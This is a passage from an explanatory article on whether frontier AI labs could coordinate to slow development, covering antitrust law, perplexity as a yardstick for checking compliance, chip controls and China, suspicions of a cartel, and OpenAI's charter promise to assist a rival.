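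These numbers depend on the judgments Gan built into his model. He also assumes that labs choose their speed to maximise expected profit, so an audit could never change a chief executive's mind. A real audit might, especially if it found something frightening. But an audit that only confirms a lab followed its own procedures gives that lab's rivals no reason to slow down.

### Why can't the labs just agree?

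Competition law is one obstacle to AI labs agreeing to delay new products. American law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay products looks a lot like one. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, mentioned this problem in his statement, which Mowshowitz quotes.

Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to worse engineering and endanger the public. The court answered that the law does not allow competitors to restrict competition on the grounds that competition itself is harmful.

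Courts also have reason to be suspicious of joint programmes between competitors. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American car makers of delaying pollution controls through a joint programme that they had presented as a way to solve the smog problem faster. The companies settled without admitting guilt.

Labs have options that carry less antitrust risk. They can share research on hazards, as many industries do, and they can jointly lobby for legal limits on them all, because the law protects joint petitions to the government. Congress could also exempt an agreement on pacing from antitrust law. This may explain why the employees addressed their letter to the government, although they would have needed the government for international talks anyway.

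Any agreement also needs a way to check compliance, because labs can hide their best models from one another. OpenAI has offered one possible yardstick, publishing how the *perplexity* of its models has changed over time, according to Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If it gives the correct next words (or pieces of words) the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then:

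perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, the same as guessing at random among ten equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so an agreement could limit how fast perplexity falls.

An inspector would have to test every lab on the same text and keep it secret, since a model does better on text it has already seen. Even then, perplexity best suits the first stage of training. A lab could hold its perplexity steady and still make its models much better at research by rewarding them for solving problems. Perplexity might be more useful alongside embedded evaluators and checks on chips than as a limit by itself.

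American politicians most often cite China as their reason for not slowing down. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei answers that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and can restrain China in other ways. He supports three bills on access to advanced chips. But chip controls work only if the government enforces them. In December, members of Congress were questioning Nvidia's former chief executive about allegations that chips had reached China through another company. He said he had not known about this. A domestic limit on the pace of AI development also would not slow a Chinese lab that trains its own models, so a long slowdown would probably need China's agreement.

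### Do the leaders want a cartel?

Critics have suspected the leading labs of wanting rules that protect their business. In 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who invests in AI start-ups, warned that some AI executives wanted a government-approved cartel, protected from start-ups and open-source competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators.

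Their suspicion has a basis in economics. The common rule in Gan's model sets the speed that maximises the three labs' joint payoff, which is also the speed a cartel would choose. Under that rule, customers would wait more than four years longer for the most capable systems, but the risk of catastrophe would be far lower. An outside observer couldn't tell from the chosen speed whether the labs wanted profit or safety.

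Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues offer an innocent explanation: firms can be stuck in a race that they expect to leave them worse off, and would welcome a rule that stops everybody. Suppose two firms are equally likely to win and, as before, the prize is 100 and a catastrophe means a loss of 200 for each firm. If the chance of catastrophe is 60%, each firm can expect 0.4 × 50 − 0.6 × 200 = −100 from racing, and zero if nobody builds AGI. Both would gain from a ban even if it never let them charge higher prices.

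If they thought the chance was 10%, each could expect 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 200 = 25 from racing, and a selfish firm would oppose a ban. The expected gain falls to zero at 20%. So whether a company has reason to ask for common rules, other than to form a cartel, depends on how dangerous its managers believe AI to be and how much they care about people outside the company.

The details of a proposal are more informative than its author's tone. Companies trying to form a cartel should prefer rules that are expensive for newcomers and easy for themselves. Amodei's proposals for evaluators and a mandatory wait fall mainly on companies at the frontier, including his own, and he has not asked for protection from lawsuits or from stricter state laws. Both facts count against the cartel charge. His support for chip controls is weaker evidence about his motives, because the controls would hold back Anthropic's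 Chinese competitors whether or not he was worried about safety. A licensing system would need particular care, since officials could end up approving the companies they already know.

A manager may also have both motives, fearing AI and being pleased that the remedy would hurt a competitor. Governments can limit the damage by setting the rules themselves and basing them on a model's capability, so that a start-up with a small model has no paperwork to file.

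### Has any lab stopped to help another?

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful rival that was about to reach AGI first, and to assist it instead. No lab, including OpenAI, is publicly known to have invoked such a promise. OpenAI came closest to joining forces with a rival in November 2023, after its board dismissed Altman. According to reports at the time, the board approached Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic, and he declined. This was not the situation described in the charter, because OpenAI was then the leader by several months and its board was looking for a way out of a crisis.

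That situation is easier to imagine now. In the July letter, employees said that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Neither company has named a competitor it trusts enough to help.
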